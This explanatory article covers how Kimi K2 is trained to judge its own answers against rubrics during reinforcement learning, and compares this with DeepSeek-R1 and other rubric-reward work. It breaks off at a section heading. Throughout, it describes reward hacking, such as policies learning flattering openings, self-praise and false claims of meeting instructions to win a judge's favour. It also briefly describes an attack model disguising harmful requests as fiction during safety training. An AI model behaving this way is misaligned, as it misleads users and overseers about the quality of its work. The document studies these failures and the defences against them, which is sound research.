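# Self-critique rubric rewards in Kimi K2's training

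## Why did Kimi K2 need a reward for tasks with no checkable answer?

Kimi K2 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and about 32 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot put the parameters online, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. K2 answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning, and Moonshot described it in the release post as "a reflex-grade model without long thinking". The main account of K2's training is the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

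After pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, K2 went through two more stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. An earlier Moonshot model and several specialised in-house models wrote candidate answers for K2, and language models or human reviewers filtered them. The second was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model has no example to copy.

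In RL the model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and answers below it become less likely. The updated policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats, for thousands of steps in a large run. For example, if four answers to a maths problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the two correct answers become more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all four were correct, every score would equal the average and the policy would learn nothing from that step.

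Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score, and the model learns to do whatever scores well, including things nobody meant to reward. Moonshot wanted scores for as many kinds of task as possible. The Kimi Team write that RL "is believed to" generalise better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to get more out of each training token. If that is right, a model trained on tasks without a score has to rely on a weaker method, imitating example answers.

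### Checked answers and trained reward models

When a task has a checkable answer, a program can score the response. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a prominent example from before K2. DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model, R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards alone, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Programs compared final maths answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between prescribed markers. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

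Rewards based on checkable answers are hard to exploit, but each maths question needs a reference answer and each programming problem needs tests. When contest websites kept their tests private, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, then filtered them using submissions known to be correct or incorrect. Running the checks also takes long enough that DeepSeek scheduled them to overlap with other work.

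The bigger limit is that checks cover only some tasks and some qualities of an answer. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its RL data because their correctness is difficult to determine, so RLVR covers only part of mathematics. A reward for the right final answer also does nothing to improve the rest of the response. R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed several languages. To make a model people could comfortably use, DeepSeek had to add curated examples and, later, a reward for sticking to one language.

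The other established source of scores is a reward model, a separate neural network that learns from rankings of answers. In the classic form, people mark which of two answers they prefer, and the network learns to give preferred answers higher scores. It can then score answers that no person has seen, including essays, on any subject. DeepSeek trained two reward models for the final R1, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The 66,000 helpfulness questions covered creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play.

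The July 2025 blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* points out that human feedback, such as rankings, is slower, more expensive and less consistent than data that machines generate and test. A reward model also only imitates the preferences it learned from, and its errors become part of the training signal.

### The tasks that Moonshot could check

Moonshot built a "Verifiable Rewards Gym", a large collection of tasks whose answers can be scored. The most conventional part covers mathematics, science and logic. The questions came from expert annotators, open datasets and an internal pipeline that extracts question-and-answer pairs, and the team added material in thinly covered fields. The logic tasks include reasoning across several data tables, Sudoku, cryptarithms (sums with letters in place of digits) and Morse-code decoding. Moonshot kept only problems of moderate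 difficulty, measured by how often the SFT version of K2 solved them, because a problem that the policy always or never solves gives every answer the same score, and RL can't learn from it.

Coding is just as checkable. Moonshot gathered competition problems with the programs that mark them, and added human-written unit tests (short programs that check whether code works correctly) retrieved from its pre-training data. For software engineering, it collected pull requests and issues from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and turned them into working environments in which K2's changes had to pass executable tests. The system that runs this code in isolation supports more than 10,000 simultaneous instances, which gives some idea of how much computing verification takes.

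Code can check only some of the requirements in a complex instruction. A prompt might ask for a summary under a certain length, in a certain style, with different rules if some condition holds. Code can count the words, but it cannot tell whether an answer has respected an implicit requirement or handled an edge case sensibly. For instructions like these, Moonshot used a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Moonshot also added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have complied. Its own data team wrote rubrics, or lists of criteria for marking an answer, for some of the prompts.

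An answer is faithful if its factual claims are supported by the material in front of the model, such as a document or the output of a tool. Moonshot trained a judge to look, sentence by sentence, for factual claims without evidence in the context, and used its verdicts as a reward. The Kimi Team call the judge effective but give no error rate for it.

Safety training began with human-written prompts on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model then rewrote them over several rounds, disguising harmful requests as role-play, fiction or academic discussion, to try to get an unsafe response from the target model. A judge read each exchange against a task-specific rubric and marked it a success or failure.

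Moonshot's "verifiable" category includes more than tasks checked by rules, test suites or known solutions. A language model's judgment of the answer determines part of the instruction-following score and, as Moonshot describes them, all of the faithfulness and safety scores. Moonshot also used a language-model judge earlier in K2's training, when it generated examples of tool use for the SFT stage. It attached a rubric to every task and kept only the attempts that the judge passed.

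In these uses, the judge answers a narrower question than it does when judging an essay. Whether a document supports a sentence, or whether an attack drew out forbidden content, usually has an answer that a careful person could find by looking, so one could measure the judge's accuracy against human labels and decide whether to trust it. The question of which of two short stories is better has no such answer, or at least none that every competent reader would share.

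### What was left over

The Kimi Team describe tasks with no checkable answer as ones that rely on subjective preferences, such as creative writing and open-ended question answering. Moonshot's release post gives the example of writing a research report. A program can confirm that a cited page exists, and a faithfulness judge can compare a claim with its source, but these checks don't establish whether the report addressed the right questions or gave the reader what they needed.

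The commentator argues that it matters if RL skips tasks with no checkable answer, because language models had advanced quickly in mathematics and code while their qualitative abilities lagged. He cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose scores on English literature and English language closely matched those of models without the extra reasoning. DeepSeek, however, credits large-scale RL with benefits beyond reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to open-ended prompts, R1 won 87.6% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, won 70.0%. These win rates depend on the judgment of a language model, a version of GPT-4. R1's training had also included writing examples and the helpfulness reward model, so the result cannot show that checkable tasks alone improve open-ended answers.

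### Why developers distrusted model judges

A language model can compare two short stories with very little compute, but using its judgments to reward creative writing risks reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. If the judge slightly favours long answers whatever their quality, the longer answers to a prompt will tend to score above average. Training then makes long answers more likely, and over many steps a slight bias in the judge can become a strong tendency in the policy. DeepSeek guarded against length bias when it had GPT-4 compare R1's answers with those of other models, submitting only the final summaries so that length wouldn't sway the result.

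Answer checking can also fail, since a wrong solution can pass a limited set of tests. But a judge scoring free-form answers can be misled in many more ways than a check that a maths answer matches a reference.

The R1 paper only partly supports the commentator's statement that it gave reward hacking as the reason DeepSeek used no language-model evaluation at any stage of post-training (all the training that follows pre-training). DeepSeek did avoid neural reward models in developing R1-Zero, first because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale RL, and second because retraining the reward model takes additional computing resources and complicates the process. The paper makes the same two points more strongly about process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the final answer. It says that introducing one "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

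DeepSeek trained the final R1 by alternating SFT and RL, and the two RL stages used different rewards. The first stage, on reasoning tasks, used only rule-based rewards. The second also covered general prompts, for which DeepSeek used its helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. Between the two stages, DeepSeek assembled new SFT data and had DeepSeek-V3 judge some of the answers against a reference solution. The paper's appendix also includes a prompt for a judge that must first write its own answer, then compare two others and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one side to the same for the other. DeepSeek therefore used model judges in R1's post-training, but not in the stage that built its reasoning. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), offers the plausible interpretation that early reasoning skills are fragile, so preference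 rewards became feasible only once the previous stages had made those skills solid.

DeepSeek also reports seeing the problem it feared. While it trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose as performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell. DeepSeek's explanation is that a policy can learn to satisfy a reward model's systematic errors and drift away from what people want. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The falling score shows that the helpfulness reward hurt reasoning, but not that the policy's essays or advice got worse. A policy that gave up some coding skill to become more helpful could produce a similar curve.

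In early 2025, DeepSeek objected to model judges because a policy would learn to exploit their flaws and retraining them to keep up was expensive. Moonshot's design six months later is relevant to both objections. K2 acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against rubrics, and Moonshot keeps updating the critic during RL with signals from the checkable tasks. The Kimi Team do not present this as a reply to DeepSeek, and they published no comparison with a separate reward model of the kind R1 used.

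## How does K2 turn its own judgements into a reward?

Before K2 could reward itself, it needed some ability to act as a critic. The Kimi Team say they gave it this initial ability during SFT by training it on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data. Reward models learn from the same kind of data. *Kimi K2* doesn't name the datasets, state their size or give an accuracy figure for the critic.

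RL comes next. For a prompt with no checkable answer, one training step has four parts:

1. K2 in its role as the actor (the policy) writes several answers to the same prompt. The Kimi Team call the number of answers K.
2. K2 in its role as the critic compares the answers in pairs, against a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
3. The ranking determines a reward for each answer.
4. Training updates K2 on these rewards, and the updated model writes the next batch.

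The rubrics include general principles, a few prohibitions and criteria that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of prompt. The Kimi Team give no formula for combining them. They write that Moonshot can make certain rubrics mandatory, but that K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", roughly its own sense of a good answer. That sentence leaves unclear whether K2 may override even a mandatory rubric.

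### The objective

The Kimi Team give a single objective for K2's RL, whether the task is a maths problem or a short story. For each prompt x, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = (1/K) Σᵢ [ r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) ) ]²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- yᵢ is one of the K answers, and r(x, yᵢ) is its reward.
- r̄(x) is the mean reward of the K answers.
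- π_old(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the previous policy, which wrote the answers, assigns to answer yᵢ.
- π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model now in training assigns to the same answer. θ stands for its parameters.
- τ (tau) is a positive constant that limits how far one update moves the model.

The first two terms, r − r̄, measure how much better an answer did than its group, a difference called the advantage. The logarithm measures how much training has changed the answer's probability. When training on a batch begins, the two policies are identical, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Training can then shrink an answer's error only by making the answer more likely if its advantage is positive, or less likely if its advantage is negative.

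The error is zero when the ratio of new to old probability equals exp((r − r̄)/τ). If training moves an answer's probability past that point, the squared error grows again and pulls the probability back. τ keeps learning stable by setting the size of the target changes, with a larger τ giving smaller changes. In practice, training only moves towards these targets, because the same parameters have to work for every prompt.

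*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) derives the formula for Moonshot's previous model by maximising reward while penalising distance from the old policy. The exact derivation subtracts a more complicated term than the mean reward, but the team found that the mean worked well.

The k1.5 objective used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In K2, the rewards come from the critic's ranking instead.

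### Four answers and six comparisons

Suppose K2 writes four answers, A, B, C and D, to a request for a short story. The critic compares all six pairs and prefers A to each of the others, B to C and D, and C to D. One simple way to turn these preferences into rewards is to give each answer its win rate, the fraction of its three comparisons that it won. The table shows these win rates, and its last column shows the objective's target change in each answer's probability if τ were 1. All the numbers are illustrative, and Moonshot hasn't said that it used win rates.

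| Answer | Wins | Reward (win rate) | Advantage | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.5 | × 1.65 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.17 | × 1.18 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.17 | × 0.85 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.5 | × 0.61 |

*AudioRSI* (2026) also uses this conversion to train models that answer questions about sound. The model in training compares its own lines of reasoning, and the reward for each is its win rate against the rest of the group, counting a tie as half a win.

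The mean reward in the table is 0.5, as it would be for any four answers, because each comparison adds exactly one point and the number of comparisons fixes the total. A ranking therefore has a winner even when all four answers are bad. Four wrong solutions to a maths problem all score 0, so the policy learns nothing from them, but the best of four dull, clumsy stories gets the same +0.5 as the best of four superb ones. Likewise, the weakest of four excellent stories gets the same penalty as the weakest of four poor ones.

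A relative reward can still be useful early in training, when the least clumsy story may be the only available hint of what better writing looks like, and a policy can improve a lot through small relative gains. But the reward can't show whether the policy is improving. If the average win rate is 0.5 on both the first and last days of training, someone has to compare the model with a fixed opponent, or ask people, to find out whether its stories improved. The AudioRSI design keeps an absolute standard by adding the win rate to a separate reward for answering correctly. Essay prompts can't use that second reward because they have no checkable answers.

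Under a ranking, response A also gets the same reward whether it is far better than B or only slightly better, because a win rate "depends on the judge only through the order it assigns" (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026). If the critic can't tell two stories apart and can't declare a tie, its guess still changes the policy.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. A critic might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Win rates can still be calculated, since each response wins one of the three comparisons, but no ranking is consistent with all three verdicts. The Kimi Team don't explain what K2 does in that case.

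### What Moonshot left out

The missing explanation matters because how Moonshot converts rankings to rewards affects which answers training encourages. If Moonshot gave 1 to the top answer and 0 to the rest, A's advantage in the example would be +0.75 and the other three would each get −0.25. Training would then discourage the second-best story as much as the worst, whereas with win rates it would encourage the second-best.

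The scale of the reward also matters, because stories and maths problems go through the same objective, which uses a single symbol τ for both. If Moonshot multiplied the win rates by ten, the objective's target at τ = 1 would make answer A about 148 times more likely, rather than 1.65 times. The scale therefore affects how strongly K2's own judgements shape the model compared with test suites and answer keys. The Kimi Team give neither the scale nor the value of τ.

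Moonshot's team also don't say whether the actor and the critic share parameters at each step. The phrase "the model evaluates its own outputs" suggests one model in two roles. In that case, every update to the policy also changes the judge, and a drift towards, say, ornate prose might change both what K2 writes and which answers it scores highly. But the team also write of updating "the critic model", which could mean a separate copy with its own training. A separate copy would be steadier, but Moonshot would have to store and run a second model with a trillion parameters. The team describe how new parameters reach the machines that write answers, which takes under 30 seconds, but not where the critic runs.

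Moonshot also didn't publish the critic's prompts. Small choices in a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts, such as which answer appears first. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of writing samples and gave the first sample the higher score about 60% of the time, although the better sample came first in exactly half the pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders would expose such a bias. The Kimi Team don't say whether K2's critic saw both orders, could declare a tie, or reasoned in writing before it chose.

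The last large gap is the share of RL prompts that the critic scored. The published description is consistent with either 5% or 50%. Without that figure, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of K2's behaviour on open-ended questions comes from this method.

### Answer length and randomness

RL tends to make a model's answers longer. In k1.5, the Kimi Team countered this with a length reward. The shortest correct answer to a problem earned a bonus of 0.5, the longest lost 0.5, and wrong answers could lose points for length but never gain any. The team added this length reward to the main reward with a chosen weight. They found that it could slow early training, so they switched it on later.

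That rule depends on knowing which answers are correct, so it can't apply unchanged to essays or advice. For K2, the team set a token budget, a maximum answer length that depends on the type of task. The system cuts off answers that exceed the budget and penalizes them. The stated reason is that longer answers can help with complex reasoning, but on other tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the extra computing. The Kimi Team write that the budget makes K2 significantly more efficient with tokens, but they give no measurements and don't disclose the budgets or the size of the penalty.

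A token budget matters more for open-ended answers than for maths solutions, which are finished when they reach the answer. Advice can always include another paragraph, and a critic may score the longer version higher. The budget puts a hard limit on how long the policy's answers can get, but doesn't discourage padding below that limit. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, for example, answers could grow from 300 tokens to 950 without any penalty.

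The penalty also affects the other answers in the group, because the objective compares each reward with the mean. Suppose answer A in the example ran over its budget and received −1. The four rewards would then be −1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 0. B's advantage would rise from +0.17 to +0.67. C's would rise from −0.17 to +0.33, so training would encourage a weak answer it would otherwise have discouraged. The worst story, D, would have an advantage of 0 instead of −0.5.

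The other control is the sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At a higher temperature, the model more often picks tokens it considers less likely, so repeated attempts at a prompt differ more. For creative writing and complex reasoning, Moonshot started RL with a high temperature and lowered it over the run.

A comparison can only reward something that at least one answer contains. If K2 opens all four stories with rain on a window, the critic can't favour a different opening. A high temperature early in training makes the answers more varied, which gives the critic more to choose between. The Kimi Team also use it to stop the policy from settling too soon on a mediocre approach. Later in training, the randomness of a high temperature makes answers unreliable, and a good style may lose a comparison because of one badly chosen word. Lowering the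 temperature lets the policy refine what it has found. The Kimi Team don't publish the schedule or a comparison with a constant temperature.

During RL, Moonshot also trains K2 on hand-selected, high-quality examples through an extra term in the objective. The team added this term to keep K2 from forgetting what it had learned and from fitting too closely to the RL tasks. Because the examples don't depend on the critic's opinion, they also partly make up for the lack of an absolute standard in its rankings. The strength of this effect depends on the term's weight, which the Kimi Team don't state.

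### Scoring with a checklist

Many developers of rubric rewards score each answer on its own instead of comparing answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, each prompt has its own list of weighted yes/no criteria, and a judge checks each criterion separately. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of the list, which makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short lists. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole list and returns one overall score.

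Checklist scores can show that every answer in a group is bad. If four answers all miss the same criteria, they receive the same low score and the policy learns nothing from them. If their scores differ slightly, K2's objective would keep the difference small. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 have a mean of 0.1075, so the best answer has an advantage of about +0.01, compared with +0.5 with win rates. Much of this benefit disappears under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RL method that divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which turns small differences into large ones.

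When a checklist's points are added up, easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. For example, a checklist for a question about chest pain might give three points for advising the reader to call an ambulance and one point each for four lesser criteria, such as plain language. An answer that meets all the lesser criteria but never mentions an ambulance would score 4/7, while one that only says to call an ambulance would score 3/7, so training would favour the dangerous answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in general terms.

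A criterion's influence on the total may not match its written weight. If the judge gives graded scores, it might score good and bad answers 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but only 0.6 and 0.4 on another. The first would then move the total four times as much, although the rubric weights them equally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the judge classifies every answer correctly. A criterion also stops helping to choose between answers once every answer in the group meets it. *RuACT* (2026) has a model break such a criterion into finer ones, and keeps up to three that some answers in the group meet and others don't.

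Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, studied how a criterion's signal can disappear even when some answers meet it and others don't. Their example uses GRPO advantages for four answers scored on four criteria, two worth three points each and two worth one.

| Answer | C1 (3 points) | C2 (3 points) | C3 (1 point) | C4 (1 point) | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 6 | +1.61 |
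| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | 3 | −1.15 |

No answer meets C4, so training can't encourage it. Answers 2 and 3 both meet C3, but their totals are below the mean of 4.25. The method applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so it makes both answers less likely, including the passages that earned the point for C3.

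When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical questions, more than 25% of prompts had at least one criterion in C3's position throughout the run. The problem depends heavily on the subject. On held-out prompts, one version of their method left such criteria in 25.1% of medical cases and 5.6% of science cases. Their full method, which also protects the tokens that satisfy a suppressed criterion, lowered those rates slightly, to 22.7% and 5.1%.

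Together with a second technique for criteria that no answer meets, it raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five medical and scientific tests from 69.1 with ordinary GRPO to 72.4. A model judge marked those tests against rubrics, so the gain means that the policy met more criteria, but not necessarily that doctors or scientists would prefer its answers.

Pairwise ranking has the same problem. Suppose a critic ranked the same four answers by their totals and treated answers 2 and 3 as tied. The four win rates would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training would no longer discourage answers 2 and 3, the two that meet C3, but it wouldn't encourage them either. K2's critic has some freedom in applying the rubrics, so it may give C3 extra weight, but the objective still receives one number for the whole answer.

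### Comparing answers in pairs

A pairwise verdict contains less information than a completed checklist. The checklists for two answers show which one scored higher and which criteria each met, but the verdict "A is better" gives only the ranking, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Errors are therefore harder to trace with pairwise verdicts. If a policy trained on checklists writes badly, a developer can look up which criterion rewards the bad habit, whereas a developer who has only rankings must guess.

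Judging two answers on a whole rubric at once also gives less information about each criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* estimates the loss with an informal analysis of a noisy judge. When all the criteria have equal weight, the information one verdict gives about how the answers differ on any single criterion falls roughly with the square of the number of criteria. With ten criteria, one overall verdict would reveal about a hundredth as much about each criterion as a separate comparison would. Separate comparisons need ten times as many calls to the judge, however, and the Kimi Team don't say which approach K2 uses.

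The case for pairs is that judges compare answers better than they score them. A score of 8/10 for a poem means little without a fixed reference, and a judge may give it freely for easy prompts and rarely for hard ones. Choosing the better of two poems written for the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty. *UniCreative* (2026) gives these reasons for using pairs in creative writing, and claims that comparison also reduces the bias towards wordy answers.

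Jia and colleagues put the idea into practice at Alibaba a month before K2's release. They first trained a separate judge from the base version of Qwen3-32B. Given a prompt and two answers, the judge writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques both answers, and scores each from 0 to 10. During policy training, the system picks one of the policy's answers at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets a reward of +1, and any other gets −1.

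This takes about 15 comparisons for a group of 16 answers, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but it loses detail. If the system picked B as the reference in the earlier example, A would earn +1 and C and D would both earn −1, although C was the better story. An unusually strong or weak reference would give almost every answer the same score, so Jia and colleagues discard the prompt when the scores are too lopsided. They chose not to build a full ranking because they thought a consistent one would need another model to score answers individually.

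Jia and colleagues also trained the same base model with a conventional reward model, which scores one answer at a time. On a test of creative-writing preferences, the reward model picked the preferred answer 64.7% of the time, against 57.5% for the pairwise judge. But the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored higher on the team's own writing test, 3.84 against 2.83. The policy trained with the reward model began to produce gibberish at times. Its answers were about 45% longer on average, and its passages explaining how well it had done the task were seven times as long. It still scored higher on a public writing benchmark, 8.87 against 8.29, which the team takes as a sign that the benchmark is open to reward hacking.

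Human readers found a smaller difference between a second pair of policies, which started from a model that had already gone through SFT. They compared answers to 166 prompts, preferring the policy that learned from the pairwise judge 28 times and the other policy 18 times, and found the two about equal 120 times.

These results favour pairwise rewards for writing, but the comparison changed several things at once. The two judges trained on different amounts of data, only the pairwise judge wrote a critique before scoring, and the two policies used different update rules. The pairwise judge was also a separate model that stayed fixed while the policy trained. K2 is its own critic and changes during the run, so the Alibaba experiment can't show whether self-judgement would have worked as well.

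## What do the rubrics say, and why do they forbid praise and self-justification?

Moonshot printed five of the critic's rubrics in an appendix to *Kimi K2*. Three are core rubrics, which Moonshot describes as its assistant's fundamental values, and two are prescriptive rubrics, meant to stop reward hacking. The critic also used rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* notes that Moonshot kept those private.

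The core rubrics describe a good answer in general terms:

- Clarity and relevance: the answer is short but fully meets the user's intent. It leaves out unnecessary detail and avoids long lists unless the task needs one. If the user expects a choice, it gives a single, well-defined answer.
- Conversational fluency and engagement: the answer helps a natural conversation along. It can offer observations or ask a follow-up question, though not too often, and its tone suits the occasion, whether empathetic, formal or casual.
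- Objective and grounded interaction: the answer is respectful but neutral, and keeps to the substance of the request. It doesn't flatter the user or comment on the query itself, for example on how odd it is.

The prescriptive rubrics are much narrower:

- Initial praise: the answer must not begin with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!"
- Explicit justification: this covers any sentence or clause that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. Describing the content is allowed. "This essay has three parts" would pass, for example, but "the three-part structure makes this essay persuasive" would not.

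Clarity and engagement can conflict. A follow-up question, for example, makes an answer more conversational but also longer. Moonshot doesn't rank the criteria, so the trade-off in each case depends on the critic model.

The core rubrics also reflect preferences that some other developers don't share. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which also compares answers in pairs, has a general rubric that, like K2's, discourages repetition and long preambles. But it also rewards answers that acknowledge the user's feelings and personal value, reassure anxious users and include vivid metaphors. If a student who had failed an exam asked how to prepare for the resit, an answer that began by saying that one result doesn't define them would gain credit under that rubric. K2's critic might judge that opening to be either suitable empathy or unwarranted flattery.

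Training a model on rubrics for one kind of task can also make it worse at another. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics. When they used only rubrics for creativity and empathy, the model lost about six points on each of two tests of following explicit constraints. When they used only instruction-following rubrics, it lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. They responded by training in stages, with strict instructions first and creative tasks later. Moonshot describes a single joint RL stage for K2, and doesn't report whether its general and instruction-specific rubrics interfered with each other.

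### What the critic may overrule

Moonshot says it can make some rubrics mandatory, but the appendix doesn't mark any that way. The two prohibitions are the most likely candidates. The rule on opening praise contains the words "must not", while the rule on justification is a noun phrase without a verb. The blog post adds "[Avoid]" before it to make it an instruction.

The effect of a mandatory rubric also depends on how the critic treats an answer that breaks it. In the earlier example, the critic ranked four stories from A down to D. Suppose A opens by complimenting the user's idea. If the rule is a veto, A loses all three comparisons. Its win rate falls from 1 to 0 and its advantage from +0.5 to −0.5, so training discourages the best story along with its compliment. If the critic only weighs the rule against A's merits, A may still come first, and training then makes both the story and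 the compliment more likely.

The "internal priors" that K2 may weigh against the rubrics came partly from the preference data it saw during SFT, and they can change throughout RL. Moonshot presents this as an advantage because it lets the critic keep up with the policy's changing behaviour, but it also means the same rubric could have had different effects early and late in the run. If the preference data favoured friendly openings, K2's priors would have worked against the rule on praise. The printed text doesn't show how strictly K2 applied that rule.

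### How empty phrases win comparisons

A compliment doesn't improve the advice that follows it, but it may make the answer more pleasant to read, and a critic trained on human preferences may reward that. Self-justification can influence a critic more directly. If a story ends with the claim that it captures the melancholy tone the user wanted, the critic can adopt that claim as its own judgment of the tone.

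Even a weak preference for compliments can matter over a long training run. If the critic picks the answer with a compliment 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, then in a group with two complimentary answers and two plain ones, the expected win rates are 0.53 and 0.47. The complimentary answers' advantage of 0.03 is small compared with the 0.5 that the best story earns. But the qualities that improve a ghost story do little for a letter of complaint, so lessons about quality differ between prompts. A compliment fits almost any prompt, so the small rewards for it all push the policy in the same direction.

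Other models have learned these habits. In the Alibaba writing experiment, the policy trained with a conventional reward model wrote at length about how well it had done the task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bonus for self-praise to Qwen3-4B's reward, and the model learned to exploit it.

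Huang and colleagues found the problem in their own early training runs, which covered only a few skills. Their policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They collected rollouts with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a defence rubric to detect praise for the user's question at the start of the answer and praise for the answer itself. Moonshot's appendix was already public when they published, so their rubric may not be independent of Moonshot's. But they describe deriving it from their own training data, which makes it less likely that the habits are peculiar to K2.

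### Why ban a phrase instead of asking for quality?

A judge needs little taste to apply a rule about specific wording. It can enforce the rule on opening praise by reading only the start of the answer, and two careful readers would nearly always agree on the result. *CARE* (2026), a method for rewriting rubrics during training, tells its rubric-writing model to avoid words such as "appropriate", "unnecessary" and "good" because nobody can judge them objectively. K2's core rubrics use the first two. CARE also keeps its rigid rules against reward hacking separate from its general quality criteria, much as Moonshot does.

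Huang and colleagues' detector applies such a rule mechanically. It checks whether the first sentence of an answer both refers to the user's question and praises it. "This is a great question" matches, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. The detector then scans the whole answer for certain forms of self-praise, including a closing note or a phrase in bold type. Any match reduces the reward for the entire answer to zero. Huang and colleagues call the detector deterministic, but the published version is a prompt for a language model, so it could still make mistakes. They report, without giving figures, that it allowed longer and more stable training.

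A narrow rule is also easy to get around. The detector checks only the first sentence for praise of the question, so a policy could put the compliment in the second. K2's rule on opening praise has a similar gap. The core rubric on objective interaction covers flattery anywhere in the answer, but the critic has to decide whether the praise was "unwarranted".

The rules can also penalize a good answer. If a user asks whether a question is good to ask a job interviewer, the natural reply may begin "Yes, it's a good question". If a user asks why K2 chose one design over another, a useful answer has to justify the choice. Both replies would break the rules under a literal reading, so K2's freedom to weigh the rubrics helps here.

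*OPD Before RL* (2026) includes a milder judge prompt. For each criterion, the judge first decides whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and then whether the answer still meets it once the judge ignores text written to impress a grader. The prompt specifies that a self-certifying sentence "must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere", and allows an answer to discuss evaluation if the user asked for it. A good answer with one boastful line therefore keeps the credit it earned. But the boast isn't penalized, so the policy has less reason to drop it. Setting the reward to zero gives the policy a strong reason to drop the boast, but also discourages everything else in the answer.

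Neither approach helps if all four stories open with praise, because the rule then can't separate them. Training can remove the habit only if the policy sometimes writes an answer without it.

### False claims of having followed an instruction

K2's training includes another defence for prompts with complex instructions. Besides using code or a judge to check whether an answer follows the instructions, Moonshot added what it calls a hack-check layer to detect false claims that an answer meets a requirement. For example, a 140-word answer might end with a claim that it is within the 100-word limit.

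The hack check penalises false statements, so it has to establish what the answer did. The rule against explicit justification applies even when the justification is true. Moonshot doesn't explain the difference, but it fits the tasks. A true claim about word count does no harm, because code can test it. No program can test the claim that a poem is moving, so a critic would have to judge the poem itself to check it. Forbidding such claims means the critic doesn't have to check them.

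Moonshot doesn't describe how the hack check works, how often it is right or what penalty it imposes. Without knowing the penalty, readers can't compare its effect with that of the zero reward Huang and colleagues use.

### Judging an invented pair of answers

Suppose a user says their basil plant's leaves are turning yellow and asks what to do. The two answers below are invented.

Answer A reads: "Great question! Yellow leaves on basil usually mean too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out between waterings, and make sure the pot drains. This covers both the cause and the cure, so you have everything you need."

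Answer B reads: "The most likely cause is too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out between waterings, and make sure the pot drains. I can't be sure from the colour alone, though. If the soil is already dry, the plant may need feeding."

Answer B should win under the five printed rubrics. Answer A breaks both prescriptive rubrics because its first sentence praises the question and its last explains why the answer is good. It also does worse on the core rubric about objective interaction, and half of its sentences would be filler even without a rule against them. Answer B gives the same advice and adds a condition that the user can check by touching the soil. It is no shorter than A, but its extra sentences are useful.

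A critic without the prescriptive rubrics might choose A because it is warmer and assures the user that it is complete, while B expresses doubt. The rubrics remove A's advantage even if the critic knows nothing about basil.

### The tilt towards confidence

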